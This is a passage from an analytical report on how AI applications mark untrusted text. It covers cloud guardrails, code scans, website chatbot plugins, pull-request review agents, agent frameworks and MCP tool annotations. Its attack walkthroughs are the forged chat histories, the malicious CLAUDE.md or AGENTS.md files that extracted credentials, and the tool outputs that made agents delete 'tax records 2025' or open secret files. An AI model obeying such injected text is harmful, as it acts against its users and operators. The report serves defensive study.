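AWS holds customers responsible for preventing prompt injection. Its *Prompt injection security* compares this to database security, where AWS secures the database engine and customers have to prevent SQL injection in their own code. The comparison is a little generous to AWS, because customers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, while AWS concedes in its post on securing agents that indirect prompt injection has no single remedy of that kind.

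Still, AWS now offers two ways to depend less on individual developers. The first lets administrators impose one guardrail on every model call in an account or organization. They choose between Selective, which respects callers' tags, and Comprehensive, which ignores them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* recommends Comprehensive as "the safer default" for administrators who don't want to rely on callers, and it applies when an organization policy doesn't specify a mode. During the preview, the options were called "honor" and "ignore". The tutorial in AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) recommended "ignore" so that accounts couldn't bypass the guardrail with tags, but its sample policy used "honor".

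Comprehensive may close the gap on InvokeModel, because AWS describes it as evaluating all content regardless of tags, but the note on prompt attacks makes no exception for imposed guardrails. If it does close the gap, the filter also checks the developer's instructions, and the banking assistant's harmless system prompt may trigger it. An administrator can check by sending a test attack through an untagged call.

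The second way is to check tool traffic outside the agent's code. Since June 2026, AgentCore, which AWS recommends as the successor to Bedrock Agents, can run guardrails at the gateway between an agent and its tools (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). The gateway can check tool results even if the agent's developer forgets about them, but someone still has to write the policy and route the tools through the gateway.

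### Audits that pass an unfiltered account

Companies often use automated audits to find unsafe cloud settings, and several vendors have rules for this filter. Trend Micro's *Configure Prompt Attack Strength for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* fetches each guardrail's configuration and checks whether the filter's input strength is HIGH. Prowler's *Configure Prompt Attack Filter with the highest strength for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* checks the same setting. Datadog's *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Prompt Attack filter enabled* requires each agent's guardrail to block prompt attacks at high sensitivity in both text and images.

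All of these rules check the stored guardrail, but the tags are in the individual requests. Suppose the help-desk team creates a guardrail, sets the filter to block at HIGH, and passes the guardrail's identifier with every InvokeModel call. The account passes Trend Micro's rule even if the code never adds tags, in which case the filter examines no prompts. In the coverage formula, *m* is then zero for this filter, and the attack success rate is the same as the model's rate without it. Raising the strength from LOW to HIGH, as the audit would suggest to a team that had set it lower, has no effect without tags.

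An agent can pass Datadog's rule and still have a different gap. The guardrail checks what the user types, but a ticket that arrives through a tool reaches the model unchecked.

These audits do catch mistakes such as a guardrail with the filter turned off. To catch missing tags, though, an auditor would have to read the source code or a log of the requests, or send a harmless test attack through the application. A passing result may make things worse if a security team takes it to mean that nobody needs to check for missing tags.

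### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a detection service on its Azure cloud, takes the user's text in one field, userPrompt, and a list of outside texts in another, documents. It returns one result for the prompt and one for each document. In Microsoft's sample request, the document is an email that tells a digital assistant to find and forward private messages. The developer still has to sort the text, but the separate field is a reminder that there may be outside text to check.

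Microsoft lists both fields as required, but client code can check a user prompt alone, and the result for documents then comes back empty. A careful caller can tell from the empty result that no document was checked, but code that checks only for a detected attack will treat it as a pass.

The filter built into Azure's model calls depends more on marking. With the optional shields turned on, it scans the latest user message for user attacks even without tags, unlike Bedrock's InvokeModel. But it checks for indirect attacks only in text that the caller has wrapped in a documents tag between triple quotation marks, as Microsoft explains in its instructions for embedding documents. An untagged ticket in the user message gets only the check designed for users' own attacks. Every caller uses the same delimiter, so Microsoft tells callers to JSON-escape the contents. Escaping changes quotation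 marks but normally leaves angle brackets alone, so whether a forged closing tag works depends on how strictly Microsoft's parser reads the whole delimiter.

Microsoft's Agent Service has a preview feature that scans everything a tool returns to an agent for indirect attacks, with no tagging by the caller. It works with eight kinds of tool, including Azure AI Search, SharePoint and Bing, and has no effect on any other tool, even when the administrator has turned it on. Microsoft also offers spotlighting for model calls but leaves it off by default.

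Google's Model Armor has one call for checking prompts and another for checking responses, but no separate field for documents. A developer who wants tickets checked has to submit them as prompt text, and any ticket the developer forgets to submit goes unchecked. The results shown in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* report separately whether the injection filter ran and whether it found a match, so a caller can tell whether a text passed the check or the check failed to run.

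Administrators can also use what Google calls floor settings to apply Model Armor to all of a project's Gemini calls, so callers don't have to turn it on in each request. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, this integration doesn't support prompts that contain documents, which seriously limits its protection against indirect injection.

None of the three companies appears to publish how many calls carry tags or fill in a documents field. AWS could probably calculate this for Bedrock, which has to parse the tags and already counts characters. The trace for a Converse call can include the number of characters the guardrail checked and the total, which are 39 and 72 in AWS's example. A customer could log these numbers to estimate its own coverage. They would be less useful for untagged InvokeModel calls, where the count might look complete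 because the other filters check the whole prompt.

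## What code scans of LLM applications show about where outside text goes

Much application code is public, unlike the cloud providers' usage figures, so anyone can check where it puts outside text. No published study appears to have counted how often callers mark that text correctly across a broad sample of applications. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It examined 15 plugins that feed a website's pages to a chatbot and found only one that put the text in the role meant for tool output.

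### How CodeQL follows a request into a prompt

GitHub's code scanning uses a program called CodeQL to look for security flaws in source code without running it. In July 2026, GitHub announced on its blog that CodeQL 2.26.0 includes a new check for prompt injection in JavaScript and TypeScript. GitHub automatically deploys each new version to everyone who uses code scanning on its site.

The check is a form of taint tracking. CodeQL has a list of sources, such as the parameters of a web request, and a list of sinks, which here are the places where the providers' programming libraries accept a system prompt or a tool description. For Anthropic's library, the sink is the `system` field. OpenAI's library takes all messages in one list, so CodeQL has to check each message's role. CodeQL follows values from the sources through assignments, joined strings and function calls, and raises an alert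 if one reaches a sink.

The help page for CodeQL's *System prompt injection* alert describes a chat page that lets visitors choose a persona. The code takes the persona from the web request and adds it to the system prompt after the words "Act as a". The developer expects something like "pirate", but a visitor can send a paragraph of instructions, and the model receives it as the developer's own words.

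CodeQL suggests two fixes. The developer can move the persona into a user message and say in the system prompt that the model should adopt the persona but follow no other instructions in it. Or the code can check the persona against a fixed list (pirate, teacher, poet) and reject anything else. The second fix is much stronger because the visitor can only choose between words the developer wrote, but it works only if the developer can list the allowed values in advance, which is impossible for a support ticket.

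Tool descriptions have the same problem. In CodeQL's other example, the code takes a topic from the request and inserts it into the description of a tool that looks up material on that topic. The model gets that description from the developer's code, so a visitor who controls the topic can write instructions there. The fix is to keep the description constant and send the topic in a user message.

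A second query looks for request data that reaches a user message. BazookaMusic (2026), in *[Javascript] Prompt Injection queries*, proposed both queries and warned that this one could raise many false alarms, since user messages are supposed to contain what users type. This query has a low precision rating and isn't in the standard query sets, so by default developers see an alert about request data only when it reaches a system prompt or tool description. BazookaMusic also treats OpenAI's guardrails library as adequate protection for a user message but not for a system prompt, because a filter that sometimes misses attacks doesn't make it acceptable to put a visitor's words in a system prompt.

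### Eighty-six alerts from Python projects

The most detailed results are for Python. In *Prompt injection detection for python* (GitHub's pull request 22008), BazookaMusic (2026) adapted the two queries and posted the results of a run on open-source projects. The run produced 86 alerts, 3 for system prompts and 83 for user messages. Claude Opus, an AI model, then read the source code behind each alert and judged whether data could really flow along the path it flagged.

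It judged 84 of the alerts true and one false. The false alert arose because CodeQL confused two classes that were both called GPT. In the remaining case the flow was real, but the code allowed only short identifiers or known layout names through, a restriction CodeQL couldn't detect. Counting that case as real gives a precision of 98.8%.

The sample has fewer independent cases than alerts. The itemized list has 82 user-message alerts instead of 83. Of these, 38 come from a single repository of copied demo applications, and another 17 come from Local Deep Research, a research tool that puts one request field into 17 prompts. In total, the listed alerts come from 16 repositories.

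Two of the three system-prompt alerts are in NewsBlur, an open-source news reader. A user can write a criterion for its AI classifier, and the code pastes it into Anthropic's `system` field, once for classifying text and once for images. The only check is a limit of 500 characters, which is enough for an attack. The classifier presumably runs for the same user who wrote the criterion, so the harm may be small. Still, the user's text gets the developer's authority, even though a user message would have worked as well.

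The PostHog finding is more worrying. PostHog makes analytics software with a feature for interviewing a product's users. After each call, a voice service sends PostHog a transcript and a summary of what the interviewee said. PostHog's code stores these in a database, later joins the summaries into one text, and puts that text in the user message of a call to gpt-4.1-mini. An interviewee could speak an instruction, and the model would later receive it in the role that belongs to the person studying the interviews, by almost exactly the same route as the help-desk ticket.

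### Text the scan doesn't look for

In 79 of the 82 listed user-message alerts, the text came from whoever was using the application, so it belongs in the user role. The alerts describe the flow of data correctly, but most don't indicate marking errors. Leaving aside the case with the validated layout names, only NewsBlur and PostHog seem to have given text more authority than its author should have.

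Marking errors could still be common, because the queries start mainly from data in requests to the application and largely don't treat a downloaded web page or a tool result as a source. Local Deep Research, for example, searches for material and has a model analyze it. One of its flagged prompts begins "Analyze this research content about" and ends that sentence with the user's question. CodeQL flagged the question but not the research content, which is the part strangers could have written. PostHog's transcript was an exception because it first arrived in a request and CodeQL could follow it through the database.

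The results alone are also not enough to calculate *m*, the share of untrusted inputs that callers mark. BazookaMusic reports how many alerts were real, but not how many model calls the scanned projects contain or how many of those calls handle outside text properly.

Following CodeQL's advice can hide an error. Suppose the help-desk developer pastes tickets into the system prompt and gets an alert. Moving the tickets to a user message, as CodeQL recommends, clears the alert because CodeQL treats user messages as a barrier. The ticket now has the staff member's authority instead of the developer's, which is better but still wrong. The advice is right for the persona example, because the visitor who picks the persona is also the user.

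A scan that recorded who could have written each piece of text would get closer to an answer. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes one such tool, AgentSecGraph, which records where data came from and what trust boundary it crossed. Its test collection contains 67 real agent repositories with 37,542 source files, and a first pass flagged 23,866 operations for review because they might be security-sensitive. That count doesn't separate marked text from unmarked text.

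### Where website chatbots put customer reviews

Kaya and colleagues studied running software instead. They installed 17 chatbot plugins on a test website, filled the site with product pages and examined what the plugins sent. Site owners use such plugins to add a chatbot without programming one, so the plugin's developer is the caller, and each decision the developer makes affects every site that installs the plugin. They found these plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025.

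Fifteen of the plugins can collect text from the site for the chatbot to use in its answers. Their scrapers mostly strip out the page's structure and keep all the visible text. A shop's description of a product and a stranger's review of it then look alike, and none of the 15 distinguished them.

For some plugins, the researchers could read the role in OpenAI's request logs. For most of the others, they told the chatbot to enter a debug mode, asked it which role the product text had, and took the majority of five answers. A chatbot could answer wrongly, but in their tests the method gave the right role whenever the model followed the instructions. The table combines their findings with the April 2025 website counts and the authority that OpenAI's Model Spec gives each role.

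| Role given to scraped text | Plugins | Websites using them | Authority under the Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 7 | about 12,900 | The developer's |
| Assistant | 4 | about 2,800 | None |
| User | 3 | about 1,100 | The user's, unless quoted |
| Tool | 1 | about 560 | None |

Only one plugin used the tool role, and it did so through OpenAI's own retrieval tool, so the platform marked the text.

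How many of the other 14 made a mistake depends on the standard. The seven that used the system role clearly did. The four that used the assistant role look acceptable under the Model Spec, but Kaya and colleagues count that role as privileged, and CodeQL's test cases for system prompt injection include assistant messages. The three that used the user role would be acceptable if they also quoted the text, which the study doesn't report. On the strictest count, 1 of 15 plugins (7%) marked scraped text correctly, and on the most generous, 8 of 15 (53%). Weighted by the number of websites, the range is 3% to 26%.

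The researchers randomly sampled 100 online shops that use the most popular chatbot plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 showed them on product pages. When the researchers asked those 36 chatbots about particular customers' complaints, 13 answered with details from the reviews. The plugin puts this text in the system role, so a reviewer at any of those 13 shops could write text that reached the model with the shop's authority. The real number is probably higher, because several chatbots declined to discuss customers and the researchers asked each one at most five questions.

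Putting outside text in the wrong role made attacks much more successful. In controlled tests, injected text got chatbots to do unauthorized tasks, such as writing code, in 25–100% of cases when the role boundaries were broken, compared with 0–25% when they were intact. A strict system prompt could block these attacks, but it was much less effective against attempts to make the chatbot misuse its tools.

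The tool role may help less than these figures suggest. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested seven models on three tasks in which a model judges another model's answers. They either pasted the untrusted answer into the prompt or wrapped it in an invented tool call, as a help-desk developer could do with tickets fetched in advance. Wrapping didn't reliably help any of the models, and it typically made attacks more successful when the task was to grade math answers as right or wrong. Taking a stranger's text out of the system prompt seems well worth doing, but moving it from an ordinary prompt into an invented tool result may achieve little.

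Eight of the 17 plugins had a more basic flaw. The visitor's browser stores the conversation, including each message's role, and sends it back with every new message. The plugin passes it on without checking it. A visitor can therefore control how text is marked, by adding a message labeled as the assistant's or, in seven of the eight plugins, as a system message. Forging the history made attacks three to eight times as successful. After the researchers reported the flaw, the most popular plugin's developers fixed it.

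### Templates and system prompts

Most applications build prompts from templates, texts with slots that the code fills in for each call. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 prompts from public code on GitHub. More than a third (20,724) use a template class from LangChain, a popular framework, that produces one string with no role. The application can still put that string into a message afterwards, but only as one piece.

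The researchers had a model record each prompt's roles and input slots. To count how often callers mark untrusted text correctly, someone would also have to record who could have written the text in each slot. The slot's name often isn't enough to tell, since a slot called "context" might hold the company's manual or a stranger's email, and the code that fills it may be in another file. The collection of prompts would be a good starting point, but it leaves out closed-source software and wasn't designed to cover agents.

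*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) includes a template from a project called pyspark-ai that has the model choose a link from a list of Google results. The template puts the results in the same string as the instructions. A row of quotation marks separates them, but the template itself doesn't escape the results. Later edits could also remove the marking without anyone noticing. Developers mentioned only 21.9% of the 1,262 prompt changes studied in their commit messages.

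Some template languages do escape text, but for use in web pages. In Handlebars, two braces around a slot's name escape the text, and three insert it raw. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tests how this choice affects prompt injection when an attacker controls one slot, such as a support ticket. Web escaping changes angle brackets, so a developer who uses two braces out of habit can unintentionally break forged role markers made with them. It does not break markers made of other characters.

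If the code puts tags around outside text, the system prompt usually has to explain what the tags mean. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed. About 0.2% of the words they classified set a boundary against injected instructions. This low share doesn't by itself show that few prompts set such a boundary, since one sentence can be enough.

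Their count by vendor is more useful. In a subset that covered all 62 vendors, 35 used at least one of five defensive techniques. By subtraction, 20 of those only told the model to keep its instructions secret, which doesn't protect against a hostile web page. Anthropic, Cognition, the Browser Company and Vercel told the model to treat tagged text only as data. Six other vendors combined two techniques that the study doesn't list, so between 4 and 10 of the 62 vendors (6% to 16%) used the tagging technique. The true share could be higher, because the researchers searched for simple English patterns that miss paraphrases. Products that put outside text in the tool role may also not need to mention that text in the prompt.

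The prompts for Anthropic's Chrome extension and Perplexity's browser assistant both tell the model that web pages and emails are untrusted, and up to 40% of the five-word sequences in one also appear in the other. Patsakis and colleagues couldn't tell whether one company copied the other or both followed a common convention.

### Why security advisories don't give a count

Missing marks might show up in public records of vulnerabilities. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) gathered 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention LLM components, and classified a random 100 of the relevant ones by hand. Prompt injection played a part in 18, and in 10 of those the software also gave the model too much freedom to act. The largest category, with 44, was supply-chain risk, meaning flaws in the packages and services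 an application depends on.

The advisories don't record whether a model was involved or which text was unmarked. They mostly list these flaws under older headings such as command injection. CodeQL uses entry 1427 in the standard catalog of software weaknesses for prompt injection, but that entry isn't among the ten most common in the advisories.

Advisories are also likely to miss the most ordinary failures to mark text, because an advisory describes a defect in particular versions of a package. An application that has pasted unmarked emails into its prompt since its first release is working as its developer intended, so probably nobody will file an advisory until someone demonstrates an attack.

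### A stranger's file with the operator's authority

The vendor's own software can also mislabel text, even if the developer does nothing wrong. Many software projects now use an AI agent to review pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. A workflow file starts the agent when someone submits one. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, searched GitHub in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's. The researchers studied the case where outsiders can trigger a review without approval, which not all of these projects allow.

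An outsider can get text to the agent in two ways. They can write it in the pull request description, which the workflow pastes into the prompt at the user's level of trust. Or they can add a configuration file for the agent, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, to the proposed change. The workflow fetches the change before the review starts, and the agent then loads the file as instructions from the project's owner, although the owner hasn't accepted it.

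Isbarov and colleagues tested both routes in real but temporary repositories. They tried to extract credentials or make the reviewer overlook a flaw. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of the number attempted.

| Model | Through the description | Through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
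| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The researchers also sent identical text by both routes to the seven models that had been successfully attacked through a configuration file. In 10 of the 14 comparisons, the attack worked only through the file. This is unusually clean evidence of the effect of a wrong label, because the model, workflow and text stayed the same and only the level of trust changed. The two models that resisted both routes suggest that better training can make up for some wrong labels. But each attack ran only five times, and five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. The vendors have received reports of the flaws, so some of these results may already be out of date.

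Two of the attacks also worked through a configuration file on GitLab and Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, one of them worked every time through the description too. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the agent there doesn't separate the two levels of trust, but they didn't confirm it.

The maintainers who installed these workflows had no text to mark. The agents' software decided whether to trust a file by its name, when it should have considered who could have written it. OpenAI's Model Spec says that an AGENTS file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray download, which is reasonable only if the file didn't arrive with the change under review. If the platform does the marking, developers don't have to, but one bad rule then affects thousands of projects.

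Deleting all Markdown files (the format these configuration files use) before the agent starts reduced successful attacks from nine out of nine to three, but it also broke one of five ordinary review tasks. Loading the configuration from the project's main branch would presumably be a better fix, since outsiders can't write there and it would keep the owner's instructions.

### What agent frameworks do with tool output

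Many developers never assemble messages themselves, because a framework calls the model, runs the tools and returns the results. A framework could therefore mark tool output by default for all the developers who use it.

For models that support tool calling, the common frameworks keep tool results separate from user messages by default. LangChain and its companion LangGraph wrap each result in a message type reserved for tools, and AutoGen has a separate type for function results. With OpenAI's API, both become messages in the tool role. LlamaIndex's function-calling agent does the same, but its ReAct agent, which writes tool use as plain text so that it works with any model, has by default put the results in a user message. Unless the developer changes a setting, a support ticket that arrives through that agent has the same authority as a message from the staff member using it.

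These defaults don't help with documents that the code fetches in advance. The developer still chooses the role for those, as the developers of most of the chatbot plugins did.

In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attacked LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. All four used gpt-4o-mini and had to summarize a status report. The agent also had a tool it didn't need, which could read a secret file. The researchers put a malicious instruction in either the user's request or the report, using four wordings. They don't report which role each of the four gives to tool output, so their tests don't show which role OpenClaw uses by default.

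The results were the same whether the instruction came from the report or from the user. Three of the wordings failed in every framework. The fourth, which described the secret file as necessary for a complete summary, got the agent to open the file in every framework except AutoGen, but no agent revealed the contents in its answer. If marking had protected the agents, the instruction should have worked less well from the report than from the user. Marking made no visible difference with this model and these few attacks. Attacks by both routes also worked on the same model in GitInject, so roles may have little effect on its behavior.

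Information about where text came from can also be lost as the text moves between agents. In another test, a component with no access to files decoded a hidden instruction and passed the result to a second component that could create files. The second component followed the instruction in three of the frameworks. In LangChain it also created a file, but a decoding error gave the file the wrong name. Similarly, when Lazer and colleagues inserted false claims into a conversation's history, the agents repeated those claims in 67% to 93% of their answers.

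Even if a developer labels all outside text, something has to act on the labels before a tool runs. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the source code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All of them can limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in a call, such as the account that will receive a payout, against a policy. Developers can add a check. In one of Lazer and colleagues' tests, LangChain's agent adopted an attacker's shell commands, which were stopped before they ran only because the researchers had configured an approval step.

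## How often MCP tool authors fill in optional safety annotations

Many agents use tools that someone other than the agent's developer wrote. These tools usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. A tool's author runs or distributes a server, a program that offers one or more tools. A client, such as a coding assistant or a chat application, gets the list of tools from the server and passes it to the model. For each tool, the author can fill in four optional hints for the client, called annotations, which indicate, for example, that the tool only reads data or that it may delete something.

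How often tool authors fill in annotations is a useful comparison for how often callers mark untrusted text, because in both cases developers must do extra work to supply safety information that the software can run without. Annotations are also much easier to count, since a server normally sends them to any client that asks for its list of tools. The comparison is indirect, however, because annotations describe what a tool does, while marking identifies where text came from.

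### Four hints and their defaults

The table gives the defaults from a March 2026 blog post by the Model Context Protocol project, with the post's examples of what a client might do.

| Hint | What "true" means | If omitted | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | True | Show a warning before the call |
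| idempotentHint | Repeating a call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside parties, such as websites | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

A client that follows the MCP defaults treats a tool with no annotations as one that may delete data and reach the internet. A tool author who forgets the annotations therefore annoys users with extra prompts but doesn't put them at risk.

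Under these defaults, an author who sets destructiveHint to true on a tool that deletes records has only repeated the default. An annotation changes what a compliant client does only if it claims that the tool is safer than the client would otherwise assume. Someone who writes a dangerous tool therefore has little reason to annotate it honestly, while any author who wants fewer confirmation prompts has a reason to call a tool read-only.

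Of the four hints, openWorldHint comes closest to marking untrusted text, and the project advises clients to treat anything a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content. But the hint applies to a whole tool, and a careful author could easily set it wrong. The project tells authors to set it to false on tools with a closed domain, and *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) recommends false for tools that access only local resources. A tool that searches a help desk's own ticket database seems to fit both descriptions, even though anyone on the internet can write a ticket. Dumbris also points out that the hint covers both reading untrusted input and sending data out, which are different risks.

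Even a correct readOnlyHint can undermine the purpose of marking untrusted text. A tool that fetches web pages changes nothing, so a client may run it without asking the user, but the page it returns may contain an attacker's instructions.

### A random draw of 400 servers

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, sampled 400 servers at random from the official registry, whereas studies of MCP servers often use popular or hand-picked ones. The sample was limited to servers that run on the user's own machine and come as packages from npm, the main library of JavaScript software. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 195 ran, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and 2 had unavailable packages.

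The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. In the same test on 24 hand-picked servers, 16 of which ran, 41.5% of tools had none. Afsar attributes the difference to reference servers, which tend to have annotations and make up much of any curated list. Estimates from well-known servers will therefore probably overstate how often tools are annotated.

One of the working servers offered no tools. Of the other 194, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. No server had annotations on only some of its tools. Afsar calculates that up to 1.5% of servers like these could still be mixed, and an earlier run found four mixed servers among 214.

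Such a clean split is very unlikely if authors decide tool by tool. The median server offered eight tools. If each had an independent 41% chance of being annotated, all or none of the eight would be annotated only about 1.5% of the time. Authors therefore seem to decide once per server. The decision may depend on whether they know about annotations, or whether they start from a template that includes them. If so, a checker that warns authors about a single forgotten annotation would rarely find one, while a change to a popular template could fix many servers at once.

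MCP's own example server was a poor template for annotations until May 2026, when the project merged *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026). Only one of the server's 18 tools had any hints before that change, which filled them in on all 18. The merge came more than a year after annotations entered the specification.

Because whole servers either annotate their tools or don't, the precision of the 58.8% is closer to that of a sample of 194 servers than 2,766 independent tools. One server offered 300 tools, so its author's choice alone could move the overall rate by 11 percentage points. Among servers, 37% annotated their tools. Allowing for ordinary sampling error, the true rate for working servers of this type is between about 30% and 44%.

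### Nearly 100,000 hosted tools

A census of servers hosted online seems to contradict these results. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) requested a tool list from each of the 9,234 servers in the registry that had an online address in late July 2026. About half returned one, listing 98,291 tools in total. Of these, 74.0% had at least one of the four hints and 61.7% had all four. The study gives a separate rate for only one hint, destructiveHint, which 65.8% of the tools set. The rates for the other three must lie between 61.7% and 74.0%.

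The table compares the two studies.

| | Afsar's local servers | Hosted servers |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 2,766 | 98,291 |
| No hints | 58.8% | 26.0% |
| At least one hint | 41.2% | 74.0% |
| All four hints | not reported | 61.7% |

The gap is about 33 percentage points, and differences between hosted and local servers could explain much of it. A hosted server is more likely to come from a company with customers to satisfy, while many local packages are probably hobby projects. Chance may also play a part, because a few large servers strongly affect Afsar's figure. Neither study covers companies' internal servers or weights tools by how often people use them.

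The share of public MCP tools without annotations varies from about a quarter on hosted servers to nearly three fifths on working local ones.

Trofimov and Novikov warn that many values may come from library defaults or server templates rather than from a choice by the tool's author. Of all the tools, 52.8% set destructiveHint but are also marked read-only, which makes destructiveHint meaningless. Only 12.9% set it where it applies, and 3.1% use it to mark the tool as destructive. One combination of values (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) accounts for 39.9% of tools. It is correct for a web search, so its popularity doesn't prove that authors copied it blindly.

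There is also some evidence that authors choose hint values deliberately. Among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% set different values for different tools. The distinctions are coarse, though. On the median server that uses hints, one combination of values covers 79.4% of the tools. Together with Afsar's all-or-nothing pattern, this suggests that authors decide once whether to annotate and then at least separate tools that read from tools that write.

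Hints filled in automatically can also reflect careful work. According to StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), the integration company now derives the annotations for all its tools from a field that records each action's effects. Someone still has to classify each action, but the result then goes to the client without anyone having to remember to send it.

### Whether the hints are right

Annotations can be wrong, and checking one means reading the tool's code. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in November for tools that can do serious damage, in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They sampled 1,000 repositories from the registry, the 200 most popular and 800 at random. They counted a tool as destructive if a call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. AI models classified a sample of the tools from their source code.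 Two people checked 60 of the results, and their labels matched the models' on the type of safeguard in 58.

An estimated 70% of destructive tools had neither a destructive annotation nor any confirmation step in the server. Another 20% had the annotation but no confirmation step. The remaining 10% or so had some form of confirmation, usually a setting that the model can switch on, and may also have had the annotation. So roughly 20% to 30% of destructive tools were correctly annotated. These estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 43% to 88% for the 70% figure, partly because the researchers' automatic filter missed most destructive tools and they had to estimate the rest from a closer look at 40 repositories.

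Omitting a warning is harmless on a client that follows the defaults, but falsely marking a tool as safe is not. About 5% of the destructive tools that the filter caught had no reliable confirmation in the server and were annotated as read-only or non-destructive. Including the tools the filter missed raises this to at least 10.6%. A client that trusts annotations would run these tools without asking the user.

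Some of these cases may be disagreements about what "destructive" means. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a tool author could reasonably call sending an email additive, while Yao and colleagues count it as destructive. Their human checkers also thought that a few actions the models had labeled destructive, such as renaming a project, were reversible or harmless.

Errors are about as common in the descriptions that models read when choosing a tool. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used an AI-based checker to compare 19,200 descriptions with the code behind them and found that 9.93% didn't match. Most of the mismatches concerned what the tool does, and often the code did less than described, so many have nothing to do with safety. But one of their examples shows how an honest author could get readOnlyHint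 wrong. A weather tool looks up a forecast, then saves the city to the user's history and reports the query to an analytics service, yet its author may well think of it as a tool that only reads.

### What clients do with the hints

Yao and colleagues also traced what 41 popular open-source clients do by default when a model calls an ordinary MCP tool. Seven ask the user first. One, OpenAI's Codex CLI, uses the annotations to decide, and another, Qwen Code, leaves the decision to an AI classifier. The other 32, which are all 16 toolkits for building agents and 16 of the 25 finished applications, have no approval step.

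In 39 of the 41 clients, annotating a tool as destructive changed nothing. For the seven of these that ask for approval anyway, this is expected under the specification's defaults, which already treat a tool without annotations as destructive. The other 32 are the problem, because they have no approval step and run tools annotated as destructive the same way they run tools annotated as safe.

The researchers tested how this affects prompt injection. They asked agents to list some notes and delete one called "old draft". The tool that listed the notes also returned an instruction to delete another, "tax records 2025". When the only safeguard was an annotation marking the delete tool as destructive, four agent toolkits carried out all 180 injected deletions that the models attempted. The models' attempts ranged from none in 80 runs for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to all 80 for GPT-4o-mini. All five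 models were low-cost, so stronger models might well attempt fewer.

Clients make more use of readOnlyHint. According to Dumbris, Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel, VS Code runs them without a prompt, and ChatGPT's developer mode gives tools a "read" or "write" badge based on the hint. None of the uses Dumbris lists involves openWorldHint, the hint closest to marking text as untrusted. Codex CLI does consider openWorldHint when deciding whether to ask the user before a call.

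Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 client applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run without a person's approval. If every client asked before running any tool not annotated as safe, this would fall to 5.4%. But users would face prompts in 82.6% of the pairs involving harmless tools that the filter had flagged as dangerous, up from 32.5%. Most of those prompts would appear because the tool's author had not annotated it as safe. People who see that many needless prompts may stop reading them, which gives client developers a reason to ignore the cautious defaults.

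Dumbris describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which tool authors skip annotations because most clients don't use them, and client developers don't build on annotations because most servers lack them. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer complained that ChatGPT showed a "write" badge and asked for permission at every call, even though they had set readOnlyHint to true, and destructiveHint and openWorldHint to false. Another developer reported the same problem.

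Two developers are too few to show how common the problem was, and the thread doesn't establish its cause. Asking too often is also safer than asking too rarely. But the author saw the annotated tool behave exactly like one without annotations, so annotating it had achieved nothing.

Tool authors and client developers also rely on each other for protection. Yao and colleagues found a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default. Its developers justify this by writing that clients already check destructive calls, but most of the open-source clients in the study don't.

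According to the MCP project, developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and prefer to run agents in a sandbox, while large companies want more annotations than currently exist. Only about 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server turn on the setting that restricts it to read-only tools.

### Directories that make the hints compulsory

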